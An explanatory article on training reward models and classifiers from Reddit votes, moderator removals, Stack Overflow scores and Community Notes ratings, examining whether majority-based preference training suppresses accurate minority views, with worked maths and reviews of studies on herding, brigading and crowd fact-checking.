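# Training AI on community votes, flags and notes: does it suppress accurate dissent?

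## How community votes and flags become training data

Users of Reddit, a network of discussion forums, vote comments up or down and report comments to moderators, who remove some of them. Users of X rate the short notes that other users write to add context to posts. These votes, ratings, reports and removals are community signals, which users or volunteer moderators produce in the ordinary running of a platform. They cost AI developers much less than paid annotation, so researchers and companies use them to train language models, which generate text, and classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harassment. But a vote records approval, and people sometimes withhold approval from correct claims. A model that learns from votes might learn to give such claims low scores, and a group that organises its voting might change what the model learns.

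### Preference data and reward models

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then imitate both good and bad writing, so developers add another training stage, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs. If more than one person ranked the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any text a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it more often produces text with a high score. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), still need the rankings but use them to train the language model directly.

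Those records are preference data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes each record in such data as containing at least a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which response someone preferred. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, points out that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative, and that both can be wrong.

To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

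P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. During training, the reward model receives a penalty of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) on every pair, which is large when it has scored the rejected answer higher. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains its reward models with this penalty.

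### Turning signals into labels

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) turned votes into preference pairs to train a writing assistant for people who reply to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for people in crisis. They began with more than 310,000 pairings of a post with a comment. A comment's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes. Within each thread, they took chosen responses from the top 2% of comments by score and rejected ones from the bottom 15%, and kept a pair only if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They also added pairs in which a popular human comment was the chosen response and their own model's draft was the rejected one. This gave 4,390 pairs, which they used for DPO. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset also draws its pairs from Reddit replies. Votes can also yield a yes-or-no label, as in *VASTU* (2026), where models predict whether a comment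 is in the top 5% of its community by upvotes.

Datasets built from user reports usually apply a threshold. *TrollSpot* (2018) treats a comment as reported only when the number of reports passes a set level, because people sometimes click the button by accident. Users with no such comments are labelled benign, even if nobody bothered to report them, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from users with reported comments.

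Moderators' removals need even less processing. Reddit's harassment filter is a language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's own tools and staff had removed, according to a Reddit help page quoted by Android Authority in 2024. Volunteers supply much of that data. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed in 2023 under a California law, states that they do most of the moderation on the platform without the company's involvement, under rules that each community writes for itself. A removal can therefore mean abuse or only a breach of a local rule, depending on the forum.

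Note ratings come from Community Notes, X's programme in which users write and rate notes. A developer can use each individual rating as a label, or use the final status that X computes from all of a note's ratings. The final status reflects an assumption about what kind of agreement matters, because X uses bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

### What happens to a 30% minority

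Suppose 100 people choose between answers A and B, and 70 choose A. A reward model that fits this vote exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This gap preserves the 70–30 split, since putting 0.85 into the logistic function returns 70%. The split is lost when the language model trains to maximize the score.

Developers do not let a model chase the score freely, because it would drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known solution for the best balance between score and penalty. For two answers it comes to

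odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((rA − rB)/β)

Here exp(rA − rB) is 7/3. If the starting model gives A and B equal odds and β is 0.1, the final odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The model almost never produces B, even though 30 of 100 voters preferred it. At β = 1, it would have reproduced the 70/30 split. At β = 0.1, even a 60/40 vote makes the model produce the winning answer 98% of the time. With no penalty (β = 0), the model always produces the higher-scoring answer, even after a 51/49 vote. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this result under the name "preference collapse".

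The 4,800 to 1 ratio assumes a perfect reward model and training that reaches its optimum, so it should not be expected from a real system. Xiao and colleagues note that real reward models usually overfit their data, and that a small β may then partly correct the scale of the scores, which would soften its effect. The ratio also depends on the starting odds. If the starting model had favoured B by 99 to 1, the same training would leave A ahead by only about 48 to 1. Such lopsided starts seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, its starting preference between the two was very often close to 0 or 1. With more than two answers, the majority's first choice may not win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens reward-model training on many people's labels to a Borda count, which scores options by average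 rank and can pass over that choice for one that nearly everybody finds acceptable.

The example also assumes that the developer kept all 100 votes. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only as chosen and rejected, even where annotators had marked how strongly they preferred one answer. If a developer first reduces the vote to its winner, a 51–49 result and a 99–1 result leave identical records. The penalty then keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so the formula has no finite best gap, and only the model's limits and the influence of other examples restrict it. Net scores like those in *LLUMI* also hide disagreement, since 70 upvotes with 30 downvotes gives the same score as 40 upvotes with none.

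Some evidence suggests that the margin is worth keeping. In *ResponseRank* (2025), reward models that also learned from how much annotators agreed needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training on a standard benchmark. The losing answer may also have majority support. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let people select more than one acceptable response, and for 79% of prompts a single-winner label would have discarded at least one other response that met the same majority threshold.

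### Minority and accurate are separate properties

None of these formulas includes a term for accuracy. A view can be accurate or inaccurate whether a minority or a majority holds it, which gives four combinations.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority view** | Training reinforces a correct answer | Training reinforces an error |
| **Minority view** | Training suppresses a correct answer | Training suppresses an error |

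An accurate minority view is a claim that most voters reject but that is correct by some outside standard, such as a working program or an expert's check. To show that training suppresses such views, a study has to measure both whether a view is accurate and whether most voters reject it, and most studies measure only one. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), for example, examines how majority labels affect annotators who dissent on whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. No outside standard settles that question, so the paper cannot show whether the dissenters were accurate. It also presents the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis, and with three annotators per post, it cannot rule out that the lone dissenter misread the text.

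Coyne distinguishes between judgements used as evidence about a fact, as evidence about what a community believes, and as an exercise of authority, in which a representative group decides how a system should behave. A 70–30 vote is good evidence that most of these voters favour A, whether or not A is true. Treating it as evidence that A is true requires something like Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. The majority of a slightly misinformed crowd is therefore right far less often than any one of its members. Independence is also doubtful on a site that displays vote counts, because later voters tend to follow the votes they can already see (herding).

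The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make a model reproduce the 70/30 split. That seems sensible for one of their examples, whether to suggest coffee or tea, but less so for a factual question. If A is correct, users are better off with a model that always gives A, and if B is correct, a model that reproduces the split is still wrong 70% of the time.

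### Three ways a signal can go wrong

Voters may reward agreement over accuracy. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which Americans read mock comments and flagged those they would report in daily life. In the first, 316 Democrats and Republicans saw 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments, worded the same whichever party they attacked. Across the five experiments, people were between 17% and 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other. Participants were judging offence and were not asked about truth. But the paper also cites earlier work which found that people are more likely to report political statements as false if they oppose them, even when the statements are accurate.

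The people who vote may also be unrepresentative. Coyne argues that judgements can stand in for a population's views, or carry its authority, only if they come from a representative sample, and a forum's voters are not a random sample. Xiao and colleagues raise the same worry about hired labelling teams. Even if everyone votes sincerely, a view that loses on one forum may still be the majority view among specialists or the wider public, and a model trained on that forum's votes would have no way to detect this.

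Groups may also coordinate votes or reports to raise or bury particular content, which is called brigading. PPC Land reported in 2026 that Reddit revokes about 2 million inauthentic votes a day, but this figure covers only the votes Reddit catches and does not separate attacks on opinions from ordinary commercial spam. Organised votes are probably worse for training than the same number of careless ones. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random in four preference datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, mainly because the flips made the models less confident without reversing their choices. A brigade puts all its wrong labels on the same few targets, where they cannot cancel out, but Shen and colleagues did not test that case.

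A platform that deleted every fake account would still have partisan voters, and a perfectly representative sample of the public can still be mistaken.

### The case for using the signals anyway

Most minority claims are incorrect. A comment that nearly everyone votes down is more likely to be spam, an insult or a plain mistake than a neglected truth, so learning to avoid such comments usually improves a model. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined user flags on Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked each one. The number of flags a user sent or received closely tracked the number that inspectors upheld, and the paper concluded that a flagged item very likely broke the rules. Enock and colleagues' participants were biased, but they still flagged about half of the abusive comments. Reddit's moderation models, according to PPC Land, prevent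 23 million views of spam a day. A developer who discarded downvotes and flags would need another way to keep such material out.

Models trained on votes can also score well by their builders' standards. Paid raters gave *LLUMI*'s vote-trained model 4.4 for empathy and 4.5 for safety, against 2.9 and 3.1 for the original Reddit comments. They did not score the same model without the vote training, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the votes. Accuracy was not one of the five qualities they rated.

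The weakness of this defence is that it relies on averages. On questions with two possible answers, a majority vote could be right 95 times in 100, and in the other five the minority would hold the accurate view.

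## Reddit scores turned into preference pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's individual forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it for training reward models and for grading machine-written text. They worked out each label from votes that Reddit users had already cast, rather than asking people to compare answers.

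### The rule on posting times

Each record has a post that asks a question or gives an instruction, two comments that reply directly to it, and a label for the comment that Reddit users preferred. According to the dataset's documentation (copied on DagsHub), a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments get more readers and so tend to collect more votes, which means a higher score alone doesn't show that users preferred a comment. The builders therefore kept a pair only when the higher-scoring comment was also the later one.

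A small formula makes the reasoning easier to see. Ignoring the 1 point that every comment starts with,

net votes = number of viewers × average net vote per viewer

If the earlier comment had at least as many viewers but finished with fewer votes, the later comment must have received more votes per viewer. If the earlier comment finished ahead, its lead could have come from a better answer or a larger audience, so the builders left the pair out.

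On Hugging Face, which distributes the dataset, the stated criterion is that the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other one, which is the opposite. This looks like a mistake, because the preferred comment comes later in the builders' explanation, their worked example and the data fields.

The worked example comes from a cooking forum. A user has to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds and is tired of using tweezers. The preferred comment, which scored 340, suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other comment, which scored 166, is about how raspberry stains fade from a dress and appeared two seconds earlier. The timing rule hardly matters here because the comments appeared almost together. The votes don't show whether the enzyme would work on raspberries, and the person who suggested it was only guessing.

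For each subreddit, the builders started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and searched for 25 posts similar to each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts. The posts are therefore not a random sample of Reddit. The builders took at most 50 comments from any one post, but 50 comments can form up to 1,225 pairs, and a single comment can appear in up to 49 of them. Cooking and baking supply 25% of the pairs. r/changemyview, where people argue over opinions, supplies 11%, and r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources, supplies less than 1%.

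SHP seems to contain no comments that users voted below zero. Each record includes the preferred comment's score divided by the other comment's score, and the documentation says this ratio is always at least 1. Since the preferred comment has the higher score, that is possible only if both scores are positive. If so, a reward model trained on SHP would get no examples of the most unpopular comments, even as responses to avoid. Any bias it learned against accurate minority views would have to come from comments that were less popular than a rival but still had at least as many upvotes as downvotes. *LLUMI* is more exposed to learning such a bias because it took its rejected responses from the lowest-scoring comments.

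SHP-2, the successor, has 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas. It uses posting times in the same way, according to a copy of its documentation on HackMD. SHP-2 also adds votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where outsiders can often check whether an answer works. The change log on its Hugging Face page dates the upload to July 2023.

### What the builders claim for the labels

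In the documentation on DagsHub, SHP's builders say each label shows which of two comments is more helpful. They chose well-moderated forums, and they advise against using SHP to teach a model to avoid harm because it contains too little toxic material. They also warn that the preferred response "is not necessarily the more factual one" and that most comments cite nothing in support. They add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

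They also warn that herding may make a label differ from the one people would have produced by voting independently. In ordinary preference data such as HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, one person reads two answers and picks one. SHP instead uses many people's votes on single comments, and it is possible that few of these voters read both comments in a pair.

The builders recommend training on pairs where one score is at least twice the other, with at most five pairs from any post. In their test on the cooking data, a model trained on this smaller set predicted votes better on pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and did no worse on the rest, which suggests that many of the close pairs are noise. The filter also removes pairs where users liked both answers about equally, so the model learns only from pairs with a clear preference.

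### Use before and since

Developers were training on forum votes before SHP. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models (also called reward models) first on a large number of pairs made from Stack Exchange votes, Reddit votes and Wikipedia edits, then on a smaller set of human comparisons. The first step was meant to get more out of the human comparisons, which are expensive. SHP's builders say that Anthropic extracted preferences from Reddit differently than they did and did not release the data.

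It is hard to establish how much anyone relies on forum votes today, or whether any leading developer trains its current models on them. Shen and colleagues complained in 2024 that reports on leading models gave almost no detail about their preference data. They listed SHP among the public datasets but tested only four others, which earlier papers had used often. They also noted a shift towards data in which models both write and rank the responses. The description of a small test set on Hugging Face's *shp* page indicates that RLHFlow, an open project for training reward models, later worked with a version of SHP. Academic researchers still build on Reddit scores, as in *LLUMI* and in ComPO, a method that tells a model which community's votes it is learning from.

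### Who votes, and for what

A small group casts most of the votes. In *Cura*, He, Gordon and colleagues (2023) describe a system that lets a community choose whose taste should shape its feed. They trained it on data from Reddit users who had chosen to make their votes public, which covered 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts. The most active 10% of these users cast 86% of the votes, so on average each of them voted about 55 times as often as a user in the other 90%. People who publish their votes may not be typical, and these were votes on posts, whereas SHP uses votes on comments. But most visitors probably do not vote at all. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) estimate that 0.25% of daily visitors vote, though they note that their data do not show this directly.

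The total also doesn't show how users' votes differ, and they differ a lot. He and colleagues predicted individual users' votes correctly 65.9% of the time by following the majority, and 82% of the time with a model that learned each user's habits. In a separate experiment, participants could tell from a feed which subgroup's predicted votes had shaped it. A view can therefore lose on a subreddit because of who happens to be active there, when different voters from the same subreddit might have put it on top.

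The subreddit r/unpopularopinion offers an unusually direct test of what people reward with their votes, because members are supposed to vote against their own inclinations. They should upvote unpopular, well-written opinions and downvote popular ones, and a message under each post reminds them. Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019), in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, observed the forum for three months and interviewed ten people, three of them moderators. One regular member had not known about the rule and upvoted what he agreed with. Another said that members upvote opinions they hold themselves and believe to be unpopular elsewhere. A third tried to follow the rule but did not downvote popular opinions. The moderators cannot enforce the rule because votes are anonymous. Once a post becomes popular enough to appear on Reddit's general front page, outsiders who have never seen the rule vote on it too.

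Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, and Eom and colleagues did not count votes. Still, if explicit instructions and reminders do not stop people from voting for what they agree with, forums without such a rule are unlikely to do better. Which opinions are in the minority also depends on the group. In a survey of the forum, 77% of respondents were male and 74% were under 25, and some opinions that would be unpopular with the general public had a comfortable majority there.

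Voting also affects what people write. Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, interviewed 20 people who post in subreddits about gun policy. Reddit collapses a comment once its score falls to −5, so readers have to click to see it. Downvotes also reduce a user's karma, a public measure of reputation. Ten of the 20 named downvoting as an obstacle to talking with the other side. One pointed out that the longer an argument lasts, the more karma the dissenter loses, without persuading anyone. If people respond by keeping quiet or moving to a friendlier forum, their views are missing from the comments, and no later processing of the votes can recover them. Other views are lost when moderators remove comments.

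### Predicting what a community will approve of

A reward model trained on votes learns to predict approval, so it matters how predictable approval is and whether it means the same thing in every community. *VASTU* tests both on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, posted in 2016 and 2017. In each subreddit, half the sampled comments were in the top 5% by score and half were below the 70th percentile. The main measure is the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5.

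The best model, a text classifier called ModernBERT, reached 0.73 when trained on all 15 communities together and averaged 0.74 when trained separately on each. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, gained more from separate training, rising from 0.65 to 0.69. The paper stresses that separate training won every comparison, but ModernBERT's gain of 0.01 is small compared with the differences between communities, which had a standard deviation of 0.04. However, each separate model had only about a fifteenth of the data, roughly 4,000 training comments against 60,000. Matching the pooled model with so little data suggests that a community's own votes carry information that votes from the other 14 do not.

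Even 0.74 is modest for a test that leaves out the middle of the range, since SHP's pairs can be much closer in score. Some of the information needed to predict scores is probably not in the text, because, as the paper acknowledges, scores also depend on timing, a comment's place in the thread and other people's votes. Showing Gemma-3-4B, a small language model trained on these votes, the comment to which the user was replying raised its result from 0.65 to 0.71. Predictions were best for political forums and worst for scientific ones.

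Language models not trained on the votes did worse. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, reached 0.62 when given a description of the community and the preceding comment. With plain instructions, such models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities liked, often because they marked down short, funny or profane ones.

*VASTU* does not measure accuracy, but one finding counts in favour of the votes. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. Where the model had wrongly predicted approval, a common reason was that the comment sounded authoritative but was factually incorrect, or lacked the nuance that experts on forums such as r/AskHistorians require. In those cases the community judged the comment better than the model did. But r/AskHistorians is one of the most heavily moderated forums on Reddit, and it contributes very little to SHP.

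### What one random vote does

Herding is hard to detect from ordinary voting records because a good comment would attract early and late upvotes even without herding. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by adding votes regardless of a comment's quality.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published the best-known experiment on how early votes affect later ones in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a social news site to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or neither. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no significant effect on the final score, because other users offset it with extra upvotes.

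The correction did not happen on Reddit. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports two experiments that ran from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, after a delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote at random. A second program did the same with new comments on a post that was gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded each score and subtracted their own vote.

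| Artificial vote | Change in average final score | Change in the chance of a score of 2,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.0% | +24.6% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.2% | Little or none |
| Upvote on a comment | Not significant | Little or none |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% | −46.6% |

The post experiment covered 93,019 posts in three groups of nearly equal size. The comment experiment covered 128,316 comments according to the paper's introduction, but 96,486 according to its methods section. Each comment had the same chance of landing in any of the three groups, yet the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. If comments dropped out at different rates across the groups after random assignment, the groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the artificial vote.

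The averages also need careful reading, because a few very high scores dominate them. Half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. Glenski and colleagues found that a downvote lowered the median post from 2 to 1, and an upvote did not change it. In a rank-based test, which extreme scores cannot distort, quick downvotes on comments had a clear effect, but downvotes made 10 or 30 minutes after the comment did not. It seems safe to say that false downvotes can persist on Reddit, but the figure of 37.4% is much less certain.

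Users corrected false downvotes on the site in the 2013 experiment but not on Reddit, possibly because the two sites order comments differently. The 2013 site listed comments by date, so a comment kept its place whatever its score. Reddit puts high-scoring comments first and by default displays only 200 per post. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single downvote may push a new comment out of view in a long thread. This is plausible, since people can only correct a score they see, but Glenski and Weninger could not test it because they did not record where each comment stood in its thread.

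*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) offers evidence on the other side. Stoddard recorded votes every ten minutes for about two weeks on five large subreddits and on Hacker News, a similar site for technology news. He then estimated what score each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it and nobody had seen its score. He checked the method on an earlier music experiment in which the unbiased result was known, and it recovered that result well. On Reddit, the correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.54 for r/worldnews to 0.75 for r/todayilearned. Few mediocre articles became very popular, and few good ones got low scores.

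However, Stoddard defines "quality" as the popularity an article would have had under fair conditions. His results suggest that herding distorts Reddit's scores less than one might fear from the experiments, at least for articles that get noticed, but they have no bearing on whether popular articles are accurate. His sample also excludes most of the articles that herding might have hurt. The median Reddit article in it had 38 votes, and he notes that a few early downvotes can deny the community the chance to vote on an article.

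Links can at least be resubmitted. Stoddard cites earlier work by Eric Gilbert, who found that users had previously submitted more than half of Reddit's popular images without success. A buried comment is less likely to get a second chance, because the discussion moves on.

### How an early downvote changes a pair

Suppose an accurate comment would normally finish with a score of 40, and a mistaken comment, added to the same post ten minutes later, finishes with 30. Someone downvotes the accurate comment within a minute. If it loses 37.4% of its score, the average loss in Glenski and Weninger's experiment, it finishes with 25.

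If a developer labels the higher-scoring comment as preferred, that one vote has reversed the label. Under SHP's timing rule, the pair would have been excluded without the downvote, because the earlier comment would have finished ahead. The downvote gives the later, mistaken comment the higher score, so the pair enters the dataset with that comment marked as preferred. The timing rule assumes that the earlier comment had the larger audience, but a downvote that moves the earlier comment down the page can make that assumption false.

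The effect depends on which comment was posted first. If the accurate comment had been posted later, SHP would at first have included the pair with the correct label, 40 points to 30. The downvote would then have put the earlier, mistaken comment ahead, and the rule would have dropped the pair rather than reversed its label.

Training only on pairs where one score is at least double the other gives some protection. In the example the ratio is 30 to 25, or 1.2, so the filter would discard the wrong pair, but more downvotes could change that. If each further downvote also cut the score by 37.4%, which nobody has tested, a second would lower the accurate comment's score to about 16 and a third to about 10. The ratio would then be 3, and the filter would keep the wrong pair as a clear preference.

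One such pair among 385,563 would make no difference to a reward model, but these errors come in groups. Each comment can appear in up to 49 pairs, and a drop in its score can affect all of them. The errors therefore differ from the random ones that reward models tolerated in Shen and colleagues' tests.

### Bought and coordinated votes

Glenski and Weninger's experiments are the clearest evidence that artificial votes can get past Reddit's defences. Their programs cast more than 129,000 votes in five months. The researchers checked from time to time that Reddit had not blocked them, and were confident that every vote had counted. The votes promoted no cause and were spread across the whole site, so they were harder to spot than a campaign. The researchers thought platforms could detect most large brigades fairly easily, but would find it harder to catch a few friends voting for each other's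 posts. The experiments took place more than a decade ago, and Reddit's defences have presumably changed since.

Some users believe that brigades affect what they can say. One person Magu and colleagues interviewed avoided other gun forums because of what they called an online army of downvoters. Another said their post in a forum that favours gun control received mass downvotes even though the forum's members shared the view. According to this person, a moderator blamed bots and said the problem had gone on for about a year. These are impressions from people on the losing side of a vote, who have some reason to suspect foul play. The researchers did not check them against voting records or assess whether the buried posts were accurate.

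A successful brigade's effect on a model depends on how the developer builds the pairs. In a dataset like *LLUMI*'s, a comment that a brigade pushed to the bottom of a thread could become a rejected example, and the model would learn to avoid similar text. SHP excludes comments with scores below zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. A brigade would do more damage in SHP if it only lowered a comment's score to a small positive number, because the comment would stay in the dataset and lose to almost every later reply.

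## When votes and accuracy diverge: Stack Overflow answers and lay fact-checkers

None of the Reddit studies checked whether popular comments were correct. Answers on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, are easier to check, because experts largely agree on what makes certain kinds of code unsafe. Stack Exchange votes are also training data, used in both SHP-2 and Anthropic's 2021 preference models.

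### Insecure code with good scores

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied Stack Overflow advice on security in Java, a widely used programming language. They extracted 25,855 pieces of code that probably used security functions. That was too many to label by hand, so they labelled only the 8,690 that had near-duplicates elsewhere on the site.

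They classed code as insecure if it had any fault on a fixed list, such as accepting any certificate (the digital document with which a server proves its identity), containing a fixed encryption key, or using an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits. Code that used a security function and had none of the listed faults counted as secure. One insecure piece of code made the whole answer insecure.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
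|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% |

Insecure answers had a higher average score, but a rank-based test found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap in averages. The differences in views and reputation were statistically significant, but negligible by the paper's own scale. So scores seem to have carried almost no information about security, rather than favoring insecure code.

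The same goes for acceptance, the mark an asker can give to one answer. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, as were 45% of all the answers. Accepted answers were secure 55.4% of the time, and other answers 54.6% of the time.

Reputation was a little better at predicting secure answers than Fischer and colleagues suggest. Of the 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom Stack Overflow lets edit other people's posts, 71 (34%) were insecure. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72.) They treat this as a reason not to rely on reputation, and a third is certainly a lot, but 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure.

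Insecure code often earns votes because it solves the problem the asker noticed. For example, when a program can't connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, switching off the check removes both the error message and the protection. The largest group of duplicated insecure code contained 32 such answers, 13 of which askers accepted. Only one answer warned against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment pointing out the weakness. Those commenters were right but outnumbered, and a dataset built from answers and their scores would leave out their comments.

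An answer's score also includes votes cast before experts learned of a weakness. In one thread, the accepted answer from 2011 recommended DES, an old and insecure encryption method. Commenters later objected, and a secure answer appeared two years after the first.

The study has two limits as evidence about training. Fischer and colleagues compared answers across the whole site, whereas a preference pair compares two answers to the same question. They also reported net scores, which don't show whether voters downvoted secure answers or didn't notice the difference in security. The second seems more likely, since many voters were probably judging only whether the code ran.

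### Shortcuts in voting

Voters may not compare the answers very carefully. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. The researchers recorded what each answer looked like just before a vote and estimated which features best predicted the voter's choice.

An answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question mattered most, and both mattered more as the number of answers grew from 2 to 20. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text mattered little. The total number of words had a slightly negative effect, which is evidence against the explanation that longer answers are simply better. People seem to have favoured answers that took up more of the page than their neighbours. Since Stack Exchange puts high-scoring answers first, a preference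 for the top of the page is partly a preference for whatever earlier voters liked.

Voters were also more likely to choose an answer once the asker had accepted it, although acceptance does not improve the answer. Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did. But Burghardt and colleagues could not control for answer quality, and they acknowledge that people who vote late, when there are more answers, may simply be less careful.

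A newer experiment found no such effect. Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, asked 91 people to rate three answers to each of three programming questions. The answers appeared in random order, and one group also saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside them. Neither position nor score significantly affected how helpful people found an answer.

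The two results may be compatible. Figl and colleagues told participants to read every answer, while an ordinary visitor can stop at the first one that works. Position could therefore affect which answers people read without much affecting their opinion of the ones they read. The experiment was also small, and because all its answers worked, it could not show whether a high score makes people overlook a mistake. Figl and colleagues cite a larger experiment by Van Der Linden and others in which scores and acceptance marks influenced which code developers chose, whether or not the code was secure.

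### Lay people who nearly match fact-checkers

Crowds do much better in research on fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from a set that Facebook supplied. The set favoured articles that were widely shared, about civic or health topics, or likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 randomly chosen articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Half of the Americans also saw the publisher's name.

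The fact-checkers agreed only moderately. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of articles. Allen and colleagues then formed small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The average rating of eight people who saw the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below 0.62. Groups that did not see the publisher needed 12 people to get that close. With 22 people who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66.

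This comparison somewhat overstates the crowd's performance, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single one and so easier to agree with. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a fourth should correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.72. The crowd therefore came close to a professional's performance but did not surpass it, which is still impressive for people who hadn't read the article. Ten crowd ratings cost about $0.90.

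Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could sort articles into true and not true. With 26 raters, the crowd was right on 82.6% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% of the rest.

Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, repeated the exercise with 45 COVID-19 headlines. They measured how often a crowd's average rating was higher for a random true headline than for a random false one. With ten ratings per headline, the true one scored higher more than 80% of the time in every country. With 15, it did so more than 90% of the time in almost every country. But they deliberately chose headlines that were clearly true or clearly false, which makes the task easier than the one Facebook faces.

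*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a less favourable result, using 12,883 ratings of 135 popular news stories collected within 72 hours of publication. Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report the main figures in *A Modest Ox*. Random and politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while an individual fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its figure only to 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same articles.

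Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of Allen and colleagues: their stories all came from low-quality sources, the stories were new, and participants received the full article. Many of the articles in Allen and colleagues' study were months or years old, so the facts were already well known. People probably do much of their voting on forums while a post is new, so Sanderson and Tucker's less favourable study is the closer match in that respect.

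The evidence since then is still mixed. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites a comparison of crowdsourced notes with expert fact-checks in which the crowd was as accurate as the experts in some settings but produced no usable results in others.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem, which dates from 1785, helps explain why some crowds do well and others badly. On a question with two possible answers, a majority of 101 independent voters is right if at least 51 of them are. If each has a probability p of being right,

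P(majority right) = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The sum is 97.9% for p = 0.6 and 2.1% for p = 0.4. With three voters, the figures are 64.8% and 35.2%, so adding voters amplifies the group's existing lean.

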